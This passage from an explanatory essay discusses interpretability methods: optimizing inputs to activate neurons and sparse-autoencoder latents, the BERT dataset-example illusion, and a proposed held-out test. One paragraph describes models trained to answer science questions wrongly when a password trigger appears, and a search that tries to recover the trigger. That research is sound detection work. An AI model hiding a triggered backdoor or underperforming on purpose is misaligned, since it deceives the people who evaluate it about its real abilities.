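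Thompson and colleagues measure fluency by cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave each token. Lower values mean more predictable text. Twelve-token passages from the Pile average 3.7, and the researchers treat anything below about 6 as text the model could plausibly have encountered.

EPO found strings that excited L10.N5 more than any of the corpus passages did. The strongest reached an activation of 10.2, but its cross-entropy was 8.2, and it was mostly gibberish apart from the word "example" near the end. At a cross-entropy of about 4, close to normal text, the optimized prompts still exceeded the corpus by 1 to 1.5 units, so only part of their advantage came from strings that nobody would write.

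The prompts also showed that the neuron responded to "for example", "i.e." and "eg", to the Spanish "ejemplo", and to misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie example, if" raised its activation further, which suggests that the model detects several phrases separately and adds up the evidence. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that dataset examples could have provided many of these insights, though probably not the odd combinations.

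For other targets, EPO reached higher values than a corpus search only when its prompts could be gibberish. Thompson and colleagues took 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers and compared EPO with a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they required a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus passages did slightly better, even though this corpus was only a fifth the size of the one they used for L10.N5.

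In *ContextBench*, EPO and its two variants beat the top corpus passages on 95% to 97% of sparse-autoencoder latents, but the comparison allows prompts with cross-entropies from 3 to 9. A limit of 9 would have allowed even the strongest prompt for L10.N5, although the limits aren't strictly comparable because cross-entropies differ somewhat between models. The win rate therefore doesn't show that sentences people might write would beat the corpus as often.

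A neuron's peak and typical responses still differ when prompts are perfectly fluent. L10.N5 reached activations of up to about 5 on many unrelated prompts, and it responded mainly to phrases about examples only above that level. Someone who called it "the example neuron" would predict its high activations well and its lower ones poorly. Neuron 1000 in layer 3 had no clear theme even at its highest activations, which occurred on words such as "modules", numbered list items and "depending".

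Dataset examples share this weakness if one reads only the strongest. Taking the top 64 passages from 500 million tokens means reading about one passage for every 8 million tokens. Thompson and colleagues warn that the highest-activating prompts may not represent a neuron's usual behaviour, and note that researchers often add passages from lower percentiles for this reason.

*ContextBench* also includes a test with a known right answer. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password such as "flower" appears, then used EPO to search for text that makes wrong answers more likely. The search recovered one-token passwords in only about 5% of cases and never recovered passwords of two or three tokens. With other models, it sometimes produced the hidden behaviour without the password, for instance by switching to a different task. The search targeted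 the model's output rather than a neuron, but the results show that an input can reach its target without resembling the input that normally does so.

### Does a sparse-autoencoder latent keep its meaning?

Researchers often read the passages that activate a latent and then give it a name, such as "magnets". That name may not apply when an input unlike any text activates the latent, because the autoencoder learned only from activations that text produces. Nothing in its training determines how the latent should respond to other inputs.

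A three-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the third component of the activation vector is always 0 on text, and a latent represents the direction d = (1, 0, 0) but has encoder weights w = (1, 0, 3). The third weight is still at its random initial value of 3, because training changes each weight in proportion to the component it multiplies, and that component was always 0.

Now a soft prompt produces the activation vector (0, 0, 2). The latent's activation is 3 × 2 = 6, although the vector has no component along d. The autoencoder reconstructs the vector as (6, 0, 0), an error of 6.3. With the latent inactive, the error would have been only 2.

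In a real model few directions are completely unused, so the effect would be less extreme. One can look for it by comparing the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the optimized input with its usual error on text. A much larger error would mean that the active latents don't describe the model's state well, even if their activations are high.

Later layers may also respond differently, for neurons as well as latents. If one number in BERT's residual stream is 42.5 and the other 767 have a standard deviation of 1, the normalization after the layer shrinks those others to about 55% of their usual size, which distorts what the rest of the network receives. This doesn't happen when the neuron is at 1.28.

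This is an argument rather than a finding. The available tests on latents use real tokens, and their results are fairly reassuring. In Cardoso and colleagues' test, three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 latents by how clearly each showed the latent's pattern. For prompts from a token search without a fluency penalty, the scores rose with activation (a correlation of 0.645), and most prompts that activated the latent more strongly than the best corpus passage were easy to interpret.

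However, the raters could see an explanation of each latent and its top corpus passages. They were recognizing a known pattern, which is easier than working one out from the prompt alone. Their scores show that strong prompts tend to agree with dataset examples, but not that the prompts would have been enough to identify the pattern without those examples.

Optimization avoids the accidental associations in a corpus that Cardoso and colleagues warn about, because the constructed input causes the activation. But it identifies only one thing that can activate the latent, and something else may cause most of its activations on real text.

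### Dataset examples can mislead too

Reading the corpus text that activates a neuron is simpler than optimizing an input, but it can also mislead, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four text collections through BERT and recorded the activations of the final layer's neurons at the marker that opens each sentence.

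The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels described people taking documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of a case or pocket. Each set on its own seems to show what the neuron detects, but the three have nothing obvious in common.

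To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of 10 sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Sets from random directions in activation space had patterns 82% of the time, about as often as sets from neurons, so a clear pattern in the top passages is no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

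They explain the illusion mainly by geometry. Each text collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and sentences that lie close together tend to be similar. The sentences farthest in any direction are therefore often neighbours, and share a topic whether or not the direction is related to it. Unusual sentences are also overrepresented in the lists. In the Quora collection, the most distant 1% of sentences filled 48% of the top places, although the illusion persisted without them.

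They found more stable relationships when they used the whole range of activations. They divided the sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. For about 1.6% of neuron-token pairs, the token became steadily more or less common across the five groups, in the same direction in all four collections. If the order of the groups were random and independent in each collection, this would happen for about one in 100 million pairs.

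This is also relevant to the claim that single neurons have little to do with words. Some neurons correlate with the frequency of particular words across very different kinds of text, although a person reading the top 10 sentences might never notice. But this is only a correlation, and Bolukbasi and colleagues read the neurons at a different position from Baeumel and colleagues, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

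An optimized input avoids this illusion because it doesn't depend on any corpus, but it can be unlike the text in any corpus. An interpretation is more convincing when both methods support it than when only one does.

### What the method is good for

One legitimate use of an optimized input is to estimate a neuron's maximum activation. Token embeddings are vectors, so the true maximum over freely chosen vectors is an upper bound for every token string of the same length in the same position. Gradient ascent may not reach that maximum, so the activation it finds is not a guaranteed bound. If a token search finds a higher activation, gradient ascent has failed to find the maximum.

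For some neurons one can calculate a guaranteed bound without optimizing anything. A neuron inside the MLP of a model such as GPT-2 computes w · N(h) + b from the normalized stream, before its nonlinear function. Apart from the learned scale γ and shift β, the normalized vector has a length of at most √d, so the value can't exceed

√d ‖γw‖ + w · β + b

where γw multiplies the two lists number by number. The optimized activation lies below the true maximum and this bound lies above it. If the two are close, the ceiling is well established.

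The method can also measure how much the activation drops when the input is restricted to real tokens. For a fair comparison, the free vectors and the tokens need the same number of positions and the same surrounding text, and both searches need enough attempts. The drop was far smaller for groups of hundreds of BERT neurons than for single neurons, which is a real difference between the targets regardless of what the neurons encode.

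An optimized input can also suggest hypotheses. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming an interpretation, and advise always combining it with other evidence such as dataset examples. In *ContextBench*, the top passages for one latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO found stronger activations with famous people from the past. Anyone can check this by writing ordinary sentences about historical figures. For another latent, the description on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, was misleading, and the optimized prompts showed that the latent responds mostly to the number "1".

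Soft prompts can help with interpretation without being decoded. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao and colleagues placed 20 free vectors after each question and trained them to make a small Qwen model perform a task. They then looked for neurons whose activations at those positions tracked some property of the question or the model's error on it.

They examined the 10 arithmetic questions on which one such neuron had its lowest activations. All were multiplications in which the last digit was enough to pick the right answer from the choices. They then confirmed that the neuron's activations differed between questions with and without this shortcut. The soft prompt only provides a position at which to measure the neuron's activation, and the interpretation comes from how that activation varies across real questions. As they point out, this correlation doesn't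 show that the neuron causes the model to use the shortcut.

### A test on held-out text

A decoded string should also have to predict something about real text. One could test this as follows:

1. Record the neuron's activations on passages from at least two different text collections. Keep these passages apart from the corpus that supplies the dataset examples.
2. Choose passages from the whole range of activations, including the many that hardly activate the neuron.
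3. Give one group of people the decoded string, another the top dataset examples, and a third both. Give a control group a string decoded for a different neuron.
4. Ask everyone to predict how strongly each held-out passage activates the neuron.
5. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations, separately for each text collection and for the high, middle and low parts of the range.

A language model could replace the people, which would make it practical to test hundreds of neurons. Also testing some random directions would show how much of the success comes from the geometry that Bolukbasi and colleagues describe.

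The choice of passages matters because strong activations are rare. If a neuron exceeds a threshold at one token in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 tokens will usually contain no such token. Someone who always predicted a low activation would be right 99.999% of the time without knowing anything about the neuron. Correlation with the recorded activations is a better score than accuracy because it gives no credit for a constant prediction.

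If the decoded string leads to no better predictions than another neuron's string, it carries no usable information about the neuron on text, however strongly the original vectors activated the neuron. If the string improves predictions only at the top of the activation range, the neuron may be like L10.N5. The most interesting result would be that people given both the string and the dataset examples predict better than people given only the examples, because the optimization would then have found something the examples did not show. The researcher should also give some groups a fluent string from a token search, the best readable alternative to the soft prompt, to find out whether any failure comes from the neuron or the decoding.
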